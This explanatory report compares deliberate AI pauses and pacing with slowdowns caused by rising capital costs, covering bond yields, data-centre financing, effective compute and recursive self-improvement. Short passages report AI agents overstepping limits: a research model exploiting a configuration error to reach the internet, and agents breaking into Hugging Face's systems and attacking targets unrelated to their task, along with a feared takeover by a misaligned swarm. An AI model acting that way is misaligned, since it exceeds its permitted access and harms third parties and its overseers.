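# Deliberate AI pauses and slowdowns compared with slowdowns caused by the economy

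## What counts as a slowdown, and what drives AI progress

An AI slowdown is a fall in the rate at which the most capable AI models improve. Companies and governments can cause one deliberately, to gain time to make the technology safe or adapt to it. A slowdown can also happen without anyone choosing it, because loans have become expensive, electricity has run short or investors have become less willing to fund AI. Whether an economic slowdown can substitute for a deliberate one depends on what each holds back, and therefore on how AI companies turn money, chips and ideas into better models.

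### Pauses, pacing and implicit slowdowns

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A pause is a deliberate halt to training or improving such models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it tightened its defences, after one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training restarted on 1 October, less than a week after news of the halt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

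Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without halting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks AI companies to keep training but to take enough time to safeguard each model and align it (make its behaviour match what its developers intend), with outside evaluators confirming the work. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

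In practice, the line between a pause and a slowdown is less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week stop to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial, error and reward. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Headlines called this a pause, which was accurate for the affected runs, but "pacing" better describes what happened to the company's frontier work as a whole. OpenAI itself said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* places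 pauses and slowdowns on a single scale of how strongly they restrain progress, and suggests that a good policy might slow development, stop it for a while, and then let capabilities grow slowly again.

An implicit slowdown is a slowdown in AI development caused by economic conditions or other events rather than by a decision to slow it. The stock market crash of November 2026, which wiped out about $3 trillion in value, may be the start of one. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect data-centre growth to slow because investors now doubt that AI will earn back its costs. They cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that infrastructure spending through 2030 will total $7 trillion, against $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

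President Trump and some commentators blamed the crash on the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and the regulation that might follow. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI stocks had already fallen hard before the vote. If fear of regulation had caused the crash, the resulting slowdown would still count as implicit, because no regulator had yet decided anything. But politics would have contributed to it, so the categories are less distinct in such a case.

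### Slowing the models or slowing their use

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing the improvement of models or slowing their spread through the economy. A tax on every query would mostly slow their spread, by making inference (running a trained model) more expensive. Withholding a finished model from release also limits its spread, but the company can still train the next one and use the unreleased model in its own research.

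Development and use of AI can move in opposite directions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, a company reduces the share of its computing spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would get much more AI while frontier capabilities advanced more slowly.

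Such a scheme needs a rule for what counts as capabilities research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label that research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that really is. They would not count everything, because companies need computing for safety research and because outside access spreads knowledge of what the models can do.

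The separation is also imperfect because revenue from customers attracts the investment that pays for research. A measure that limits use will therefore eventually slow development too, though nobody could say in advance by how much.

### From money to models

Training and running AI models takes compute, or raw calculation. Compute comes from specialised chips housed in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Companies have to pay for all this before the revenue arrives. The largest cloud companies can use their own profits, while younger firms rely on borrowed money. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the buildout could require investment of 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032, with debt covering a growing share. Data centres also take longer to build than software takes to write, so a change in funding takes time to affect the number of chips in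 use.

AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Final training runs, the large runs that produce new models, take up only about 10% of R&D compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. The rest goes to trying out ideas, generating artificial training data, and failed runs. The 10% figure rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year, so the true share could differ a lot between companies. If it is even roughly right, a limit on giant training runs would leave most R&D compute unrestricted.

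What the research machine produces is better methods, or algorithmic progress: the same capability for less compute. It needs people as well as chips. Researchers propose changes and program the experiments, and the experiments then use up R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that each is only as useful as the other allows, and borrows a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to express this:

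software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the pace. Halving R&D compute while keeping every researcher cuts it by roughly 27%. The exponents are a modelling choice, so these figures are not precise, but it is plausible that a chip shortage would slow research without stopping it. "Labour" here includes work that AI systems do, and that part has changed the most in 2026.

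### Effective compute

A model improves because its developers used more compute to train it, or because they used the compute better. A short formula combines the two:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A is algorithmic efficiency, how much useful training developers get from each operation, relative to some starting date. E is effective compute, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also describes as training compute times the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover.

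If a company tripled its training compute in a year and doubled its algorithmic efficiency, its effective compute would grow sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the two gains add together. This gives log E = log C + log A, where E is effective compute, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. People in the field therefore add the growth of compute to the growth of algorithms when they estimate how fast AI is progressing.

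If a funding shortage stopped C from growing in this invented example, effective compute would still double over the year. Measured in logarithms, the freeze would remove about 61% of the growth.

C and A are not fully independent. Cutting a company's compute takes away chips for the experiments that raise A, and many methods are useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A company limited to small runs would get almost nothing from that design.

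Effective compute is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the direct measures give conflicting results. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, when a model learns to write code or solve science problems.

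METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human would need for them. In its original plot, that length doubled every four months. METR's November 2026 update found that the exponential growth continued for some abilities, while judgment lagged. When models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Any claim that a slowdown delayed AI by "six months" therefore depends on how progress is measured.

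### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. But experiments still need chips, which limits how much research can speed up, and each further gain takes more work than the last because the easy ideas are found first.

By 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the preceding year as in the twelve months before, and credited AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

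Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more labour a doubling would require. If compute and methods each supplied half of the original growth, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must contribute three times as much as they did to double the total. Cotra's own range is two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding new methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easy ideas having already been found, the figure is perhaps ten times. This is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

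Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A company has a strong incentive to buy more chips when its researchers become far more productive, and including those purchases lowers AI's share to below half. The more of the speed-up comes from extra chips, the more of it a chip shortage could undo, whether the shortage came from regulation or from conditions in the bond market.

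The outcome of the loop is even less settled. Cotra estimates that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would give superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, but calls that extrapolation naive. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of a sudden take-off.

### Why slow down, and why now

People who want slower progress mostly fear that developers will lose control of their systems, that criminals or terrorists will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that institutions will fail to keep up. Many of them stopped seeing loss of control as hypothetical after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Laws,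 labour markets and public debate don't speed up to match AI, so mass unemployment could arrive before anyone has designed a response. But a delay would also postpone AI's benefits, above all new medicines, which Amodei stresses too.

By December 2026, AI progress had sped up, capital had become more expensive, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered figures the public might use to follow the pace, including AI's share of the research and how compute is divided. However, Condon reported President Trump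 as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Higher interest rates and a deliberate policy might both slow AI, and their effects can be compared on four points. The first is how much each reduces the growth of effective compute, after better methods have made up part of the loss. The second is whether each slows the dangerous part, such as AI systems speeding up their own development, or mainly the building of data centres that serve customers. The third is whether each slows the leaders or the poorer companies behind them. The fourth is what happens when the slowdown ends, since unused chips and untried methods may have piled up and could allow a sudden jump.

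## How higher capital costs reach AI companies

A company builds a data centre when it expects the income to cover the return that lenders and shareholders require. This required return, called the cost of capital, rose in 2026 because the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, was fighting inflation and bond investors were protecting themselves against it. Neither was trying to slow AI. How much the increase holds back construction depends mostly on who is building, and sometimes on whether anyone will lend to them.

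### From the central bank to the building site

The Fed sets the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Data-centre developers don't borrow at that rate, but it affects the yield on ten-year government bonds. Investors who buy these bonds give up ten years of short-term interest, so they accept a yield of roughly the average overnight rate they expect over the decade, plus a premium for committing their money for so long. The ten-year yield can therefore move a lot even when the Fed hardly changes its rate.

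Interest rates rose in 2026. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept its target range at 3.50–3.75%. In September, the Federal Reserve raised it by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4.00%, the first increase in three years, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Fed chair Warsh says price stability is key*. The ten-year Treasury yield rose much more. It was 4.19% in January, 4.58% in mid-July according to Bankrate's *Ten-Year Treasury Constant Maturity* (2026), and 5.29% at the end of September.

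The Fed held its rate on 28 October, and the ten-year yield slipped to 4.84% by early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). But on 4 December the yield was back at 5.04% even after a weak jobs report, and analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates the following week, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์'s *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026). Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reported that traders were betting on at least three increases by the end of 2027.

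Lenders price company debt by adding a credit spread to the government yield. The spread is extra interest for the risk that the borrower won't repay. A hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, pays a small spread, while a developer borrowing against a single unfinished building pays a larger one. By late October, some bonds for US data-centre projects yielded as much as 7.2% despite an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to safer debt (Bloomberg, cited in 董, 2026, *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*). That was about two percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield.

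Many projects begin with a construction loan. A few banks commit to the whole sum and then sell most of it to other investors, which frees them to lend again. In September, traders quoted a loan of roughly $18 billion for Oracle's Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico, at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI債務市場急凍*. An investor who pays 90 cents on the dollar collects the same interest as one who paid full price, and gains another ten cents when the loan matures. Investors who can buy on those terms will not fund a similar new project at the old rate.

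Banks including Santander and Jefferies struggled to sell their parts of the Oracle loan. Investors worried about construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and whether the site would get its electricity. The rating agency S&P had already cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in July. A bank that cannot sell its old loans has less room to make new ones, so these worries raised borrowing costs for the next project even though they did not come from the Fed.

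The data centre developer then compares the expected interest payments with the expected rent and decides whether to build, shrink, postpone or drop the project. Projects already under way usually continue, because most of the money has been spent. Higher capital costs therefore reduce the supply of computing power mainly by preventing new data centres from being started.

### Cash, then debt, then shares

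Companies usually prefer to fund investment with their own profits, then with loans, and last by selling new shares. Economists call this the financing pecking order. A company that uses its own profits doesn't have to persuade anyone. Lenders know less about a project than its managers do, so they charge higher interest to cover the uncertainty. When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders give up part of their future profits, and buyers suspect that managers are selling because the price is too high.

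Economist Menzie Chinn's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, published on Econbrowser, explains why interest rates could have little effect on AI investment for years and then begin to matter. A company that invests its own cash gives up the interest it could have earned on Treasury bonds, but the cost of using that cash depends only loosely on the bond market. Once investment exceeds cash flow, the company has to borrow from bondholders at the current yield, and a rise in that yield can make a project no longer worthwhile.

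A company that funds its investment from its own cash flow can quickly outgrow it. For example, a company with $100 billion of yearly cash flow can invest $80 billion without borrowing. If its investment grows to $180 billion while its cash flow grows to $110 billion, it must find $70 billion elsewhere, or nearly two-fifths of its spending.

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Fed wrote that strong cash flows had limited how much the hyperscalers needed to borrow, at least until that year. By October, companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report.

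Some of the richest companies are now turning to shareholders as well. According to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), Meta plans to raise $95 billion in equity, and Oracle plans to raise $20 billion from a mix of shares and bonds. S&P lowered its credit outlook on Meta to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans. A committee at Meta advised raising money early, "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Expecting scarce capital can therefore lead companies to raise money sooner, and a tighter market may increase borrowing for a while.

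Higher capital costs also reach AI companies through commitments other than the debt on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed counted about $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, and that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' debt. In a typical arrangement, a developer borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it. The lender relies on the rent for repayment. The hyperscaler borrows nothing itself, but the developer's interest costs end up in the rent, at least for leases not yet negotiated.

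### What two percentage points cost

A standard formula gives the yearly income that an asset must earn to repay its price along with the return that investors require:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the price of the asset, r is the required yearly return, n is the number of years the asset lasts, and A is the income needed each year after running costs such as electricity. The following figures are for $100 million spent on each kind of asset.

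| Asset | Yearly income needed at 6% | Yearly income needed at 8% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last five years | $23.7 million | $25.0 million | 5.5% |
| Buildings and power equipment that last twenty years | $8.7 million | $10.2 million | 17% |

Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so most of the income they earn goes towards replacing them. Chips bought for $100 million have to earn back $20 million of that price every year, whatever the interest rate. A building bought for the same price has to earn back only $5 million a year, so the return to investors makes up much more of the income it needs. If a project spent 60% of its budget on chips and 40% on long-lived assets, a rise in the cost of capital from 6% to 8% would raise the income it needs by about 8%.

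The actual rise in 2026 was smaller, with the ten-year yield going up by about 0.85 percentage points between January and 4 December. If the required return rises by the same amount from 6%, the income needed goes up by about 2% for chips and 7% for buildings. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 46% from the second quarter to the third. A developer who expects demand to keep growing at anything like that rate will not cancel a data centre because the income it needs has risen by a few per cent.

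A delay does much more damage. If the chips arrive on time but stand idle for a year because the site has no power, they have four years instead of five to earn back their cost. At an unchanged 6%, they must then bring in about 29% more income each year. That is one reason lenders to data centres look so closely at permits and grid connections.

The formula assumes a steady income, but rents for older chips tend to fall as better ones come out, so the owner has to earn back more of the price early on.

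### When lenders refuse

Borrowers can't always get a loan by offering a higher interest rate. A higher rate makes default more likely, and the borrowers most willing to accept it are those who doubt they will repay. Above some rate, a lender does better by refusing the loan.

Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips and pay for them largely with debt, are the closest to that point. In mid-October, bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, yielded 15%, while its business needs to borrow at about 6% to be viable, according to Weber and colleagues. The market yield does not change the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold, but it shows what a new lender would want. Borrowing at 15% instead of 6% would raise the yearly income needed by about 26% for chips and 83% for buildings.

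Very little of that gap came from the Fed. CoreWeave has $72 billion in liabilities. It signs leases of fifteen years or more on data centres and rents out their capacity for shorter periods. According to press reports collected in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default. Its chief executive called the sell-off irrational, and the bonds recovered somewhat. Its shares had fallen a long way but were still 60% above their price at its stock-market debut 18 months earlier.

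Other companies have been unable to raise the money they need. Firmus Grid, an Australian data-centre company, tried to list its shares at a valuation of $30 billion after a year with $59 million in revenue. Investors would not buy even at a lower price. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has not completed any data centres and needs $174 billion to deliver on its contracts. It put its share sale on hold. Another neocloud, Nebius, has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion that its plans require. Parekh quotes a data-centre executive who told the *Financial Times*, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre."

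Even OpenAI was somewhat affected. Ma reports that it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion.

Banks and funds also cap how much they put into one industry, and a lender at its cap has to turn down good projects along with bad ones. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said in October that the bank was close to its cap, according to Ma. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the largest US banks have almost $1 trillion of exposure to the financing of advanced computing. Bond investors have a similar problem. Credit strategists warn in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) that years of poorly signalled AI bond sales are straining investors' portfolios.

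### The September lull and what followed

AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June 2026 and about $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. There were no AI deals in the US investment-grade bond market in September. Yields peaked that same month, but the timing alone doesn't prove that higher rates caused the fall in borrowing.

Morgan Stanley's analysts disagreed and called September's slowdown in AI bond issuance a pause. They gave three reasons, only one of which was the rise in yields, which forced some developers to renegotiate their projects. Companies had also borrowed heavily before the summer ended, so they had less need to borrow again so soon. Finally, opposition to new data centres and shortages of power and permits were delaying projects. Total AI borrowing had reached $466 billion by the end of September, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*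 (高) reports these figures and the analysts' reasoning.

Borrowing picked up again. Within a few weeks, Microsoft raised $25 billion in debt and SpaceX closed a $40 billion debt financing, according to Ma. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported a market estimate of $599 billion in AI-related issuance for 2026 as of 28 November. If that total counts the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, companies issued about $130 billion in October and November, more per month than their average for the first nine months of the year. But the totals are hard to compare. The Fed's count had already passed $680 billion by October because it covers a different set of deals.

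The Fed found in November that credit spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since its previous report, while those on riskier bonds had widened slightly. Both remained narrower than their long-run norm. But insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle had become much more expensive, according to 董's account of Bloomberg's reporting.

The hyperscalers kept raising their planned capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in their case mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. After they published their third-quarter results, they were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Ma. Morgan Stanley expected more, about $1.4 trillion in 2027 from six companies. Shareholders disliked these plans, and several of the companies' shares fell sharply.

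The chipmaker Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, double that of a year earlier, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Customers must have placed many of the orders behind this revenue before yields peaked, so it is a poor measure of the effect of higher capital costs. Orders for delivery in late 2027 would be a better measure.

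In late November the Bank of England expressed concern about AI borrowing, calling the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). "Circular" refers to deals in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies put up as security for loans. Such support lets weak borrowers keep operating after ordinary lenders stop lending to them, which delays the effect of tight credit. It also means one borrower's failure could hurt the supplier and its other customers at the same time.

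### Does AI investment respond to interest rates?

Many investors think higher capital costs barely affect AI companies. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn't answer to the Fed*, observes that the AI giants keep borrowing as rates rise, which weakens the Fed's main tool against inflation. A company that expects to earn 30% on a data centre will build it whether it borrows at 6% or 8%.

Competition further weakens the effect of higher capital costs. William English, a Yale economist who used to work at the Fed, points out that a company that wants to be among the winners has to get there first. Its managers then weigh the interest on a loan against what the company would lose by falling behind, and almost any loan seems worth taking. Morgan Stanley also considers the strongest hyperscalers, which as a group hold more cash than debt, largely insensitive to high rates.

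Fed chair Kevin Warsh challenged this view at a press conference on 28 October. He said that "interest rates get in the cracks" and affect almost everything directly or indirectly. As evidence, he pointed to wider credit spreads on some assets and choosier investors (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*).

Marc Giannoni, chief US economist at Barclays, agrees with Warsh. He argues that the technology giants may not need to borrow, but the companies that build and run data centres around them do. Vincent Reinhart of BNY Investments worries about a breaking point beyond which spending would shrink far more than the Fed's models predict. *新美联储通讯社：沃什暗示"高利率压制AI热潮"*, by 董, summarises the *Wall Street Journal* article in which their comments and English's appeared.

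Higher rates may be limiting investment even as it rises. Hyperscalers might have planned to invest even more with the ten-year yield at 4%, but nobody can observe what they would have done. The argument from high returns also holds only while investors expect those returns. According to Ma, the $3.6 trillion in revenue that Gartner forecasts through 2030 is less than half of the $8.5 trillion needed for the data centres to pay off. If investors came to expect that shortfall, an 8% cost of capital that looked trivial next to a 30% return would matter much more.

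Still, the annuity figures suggest that the rise in safe yields during 2026 was too small to change a hyperscaler's plans or explain CoreWeave's troubles. Weak borrowers were under pressure mostly because lenders doubted them. Higher yields probably added to those doubts, since an investor who can earn 5% from the US government has less reason to risk money on a half-built data centre. So Warsh is right that AI companies are not immune, but the effect in 2026 fell mostly on companies that rent out computing power, and much less on the large companies that supply most of the capital.

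This unevenness creates a problem for the Fed. Jonathan Pingle, chief US economist at UBS, says the Fed almost needs two interest rates, one for the AI boom and another for everyone else. Raising its single rate would hurt homebuyers and small businesses long before it deterred a hyperscaler.

### How the AI boom affects interest rates

AI investment also raises AI companies' own borrowing costs, because it adds to inflation and the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates. Data-centre builders compete with other industries for electricity, equipment and skilled workers, which raises prices. By July, spending on AI-related equipment and software had grown by nearly 20% over four quarters, as Federal Reserve chairman Warsh noted in *Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). In October he named the investment surge as one cause of higher inflation, according to Kurtenbach. *Fed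 Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster price increases, and that many signalled support for further rate rises after October's inflation figures.

AI investment also competes for savings. By late October, governments and companies worldwide had raised $6.61 trillion from bonds in 2026, 15% more than a year before. Cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the increase, and Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to 董. When borrowers want more money than savers want to lend, yields rise until the two match. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, sees this putting upward pressure on the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it.

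Expectations of growth might also push interest rates up, because people who believe that AI will make them richer have less reason to save now. But PIMCO, a large bond investor, found that rates fell on the days when important models were released. It studied the interest rate, after inflation, that investors expected for the five years starting five years ahead. On the 43 days since January 2023 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, that rate fell by a total of about one percentage point. It rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days combined.

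PIMCO suggests that new AI models make people worry about their jobs, so they save more and buy safe bonds. Investors may also expect faster growth to raise tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. Roughly half of the fall in yields came from a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, which is consistent with either explanation.

Forty-three days is a small sample, and PIMCO, as a bond manager, has an interest in good news for bonds, although researchers at MIT have reported similar results. PIMCO's finding is also compatible with the argument about savings. Investors learn what AI can do on release days, but companies sell bonds to pay for data centres on other days. Better models could lower long-term rates while the cost of building their infrastructure raises rates by more.

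Part of this pressure would ease if construction stopped. If lenders abandoned the neoclouds, demand for savings, power equipment and construction workers would fall, the Fed would have less inflation to fight, and yields would probably come down. The hyperscalers could then borrow more cheaply and buy chips and sites from the failed companies. But expensive energy, tariffs and government deficits also kept yields high in 2026, and less borrowing by AI companies would not remove those pressures.

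## Whether scarcer money slows the models themselves

The neoclouds that lost their lenders in 2026 will build fewer data centres than they had planned, but this won't necessarily slow the improvement of AI models soon. Companies ordered the chips that train today's models long before yields peaked, they can move those chips from one use to another, and better methods keep getting more out of each chip. However, researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so a shortage that lasted for years could slow improvement far more than one that lasted for months.

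### How long a cancelled project takes to matter

The lead time of an investment is the wait between planning it and using what it pays for. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how this wait grows with the size of the project.

| What a company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
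| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A very large data centre that failed to get funding in September 2026, when yields peaked, would have opened between late 2028 and late 2029. Until then, the supply of computing power depends mostly on existing loans. The effect could arrive sooner if companies stopped buying chips for nearly finished buildings, since those orders take only about half a year. Some builders are also much faster than the times in the table. Elon Musk's xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

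Epoch AI expects long lead times to slow the growth of compute even if interest rates don't change. Few investors will commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They fund one step and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Epoch AI also says the effect could be half as large. Higher capital costs would make investors even more cautious.

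### Moving chips to research

A company waiting for new chips can shift more of its existing compute to final training runs, which take up only about a tenth of R&D compute. If it raised that share from 10% to 20% with a fixed stock of chips, it would double the compute for its next model, the same increase as six months of growth at a fourfold yearly pace. Its experiments would lose about 11% of their compute, which would slow the discovery of new methods by only about 5%, using the exponents in Greenblatt's formula.

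Raising the share to 40% would make up for a full year of missing growth, but new methods would arrive about 17% more slowly. These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's judgment that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years after their total compute slowed. The company can only do this once or twice before it has little compute left to move.

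An AI company can also move chips from serving customers to R&D. If 40% of its compute serves customers and the rest goes to R&D, moving half of the customers' share gives R&D a third more compute. A company that has trouble borrowing would find this hard, because it needs revenue from customers to replace the loans. Tight credit may even push it to sell more inference and do less research. Larsen and Dean propose this shift from research to inference as a deliberate policy.

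### How much of the growth comes from compute

The formula E = C × A gives a first estimate of what happens once chips do run short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, A, grows about sixfold a year. For illustration, we can assume that training compute, C, grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it was growing four to five times a year, but AI companies keep the current figures secret.

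If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make it six times as effective, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.39 and methods 1.79, for a total of 3.18. If compute grows only twofold a year, its contribution falls to 0.69 and the total to 2.48, so progress is about 22% slower. If compute stops growing, only the 1.79 from methods remains, and progress is about 44% slower.

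The company used to need twelve months for a 24-fold gain. If its compute only doubles each year, the same gain takes about 15 months, and if its compute doesn't grow at all, it takes about 21.

These percentages depend on how fast methods improve, which is quite uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that methods improve 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains at AI companies.

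| Yearly gain from better methods | Slowdown if compute grows twofold instead of fourfold | Slowdown if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 26% | 53% |
| 6-fold | 22% | 44% |
| 10-fold | 19% | 38% |

A chip shortage matters less when methods improve faster. But all of these figures are based on the assumption that methods would keep improving at the same pace with fewer chips.

### Better methods need experiments

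Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting research. In their model, two numbers govern how methods improve. One, λ, describes how strongly extra experiment compute raises the flow of new methods. The other, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily for long enough, the model settles into a simple relation:

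growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of experiment compute

An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ / β at about 0.95, so methods improve almost as fast as compute grows, with both rates measured on a log scale. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of methods too, and progress would slow by 50% instead of 22%. If the model also includes human researchers, and OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still slows progress by about 45%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would remove about 90% of progress in the long run.

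The long run matters here. A company whose compute stops growing still has all its old chips, so its researchers can run as many experiments next month as they did this month. They slow down because each new idea takes more experiments than the last. If compute is frozen, the model gives the yearly pace of algorithmic progress after t years as

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t)

where g₀ is the pace at the start. With the 3.5-fold yearly gain, g₀ is about 1.27. If λ equals 1, the pace halves after nine months. If λ is 0.5, it takes eighteen. These two values of λ are only examples, but they show why a brief squeeze on funding could leave research almost unaffected while a squeeze of three or four years would not.

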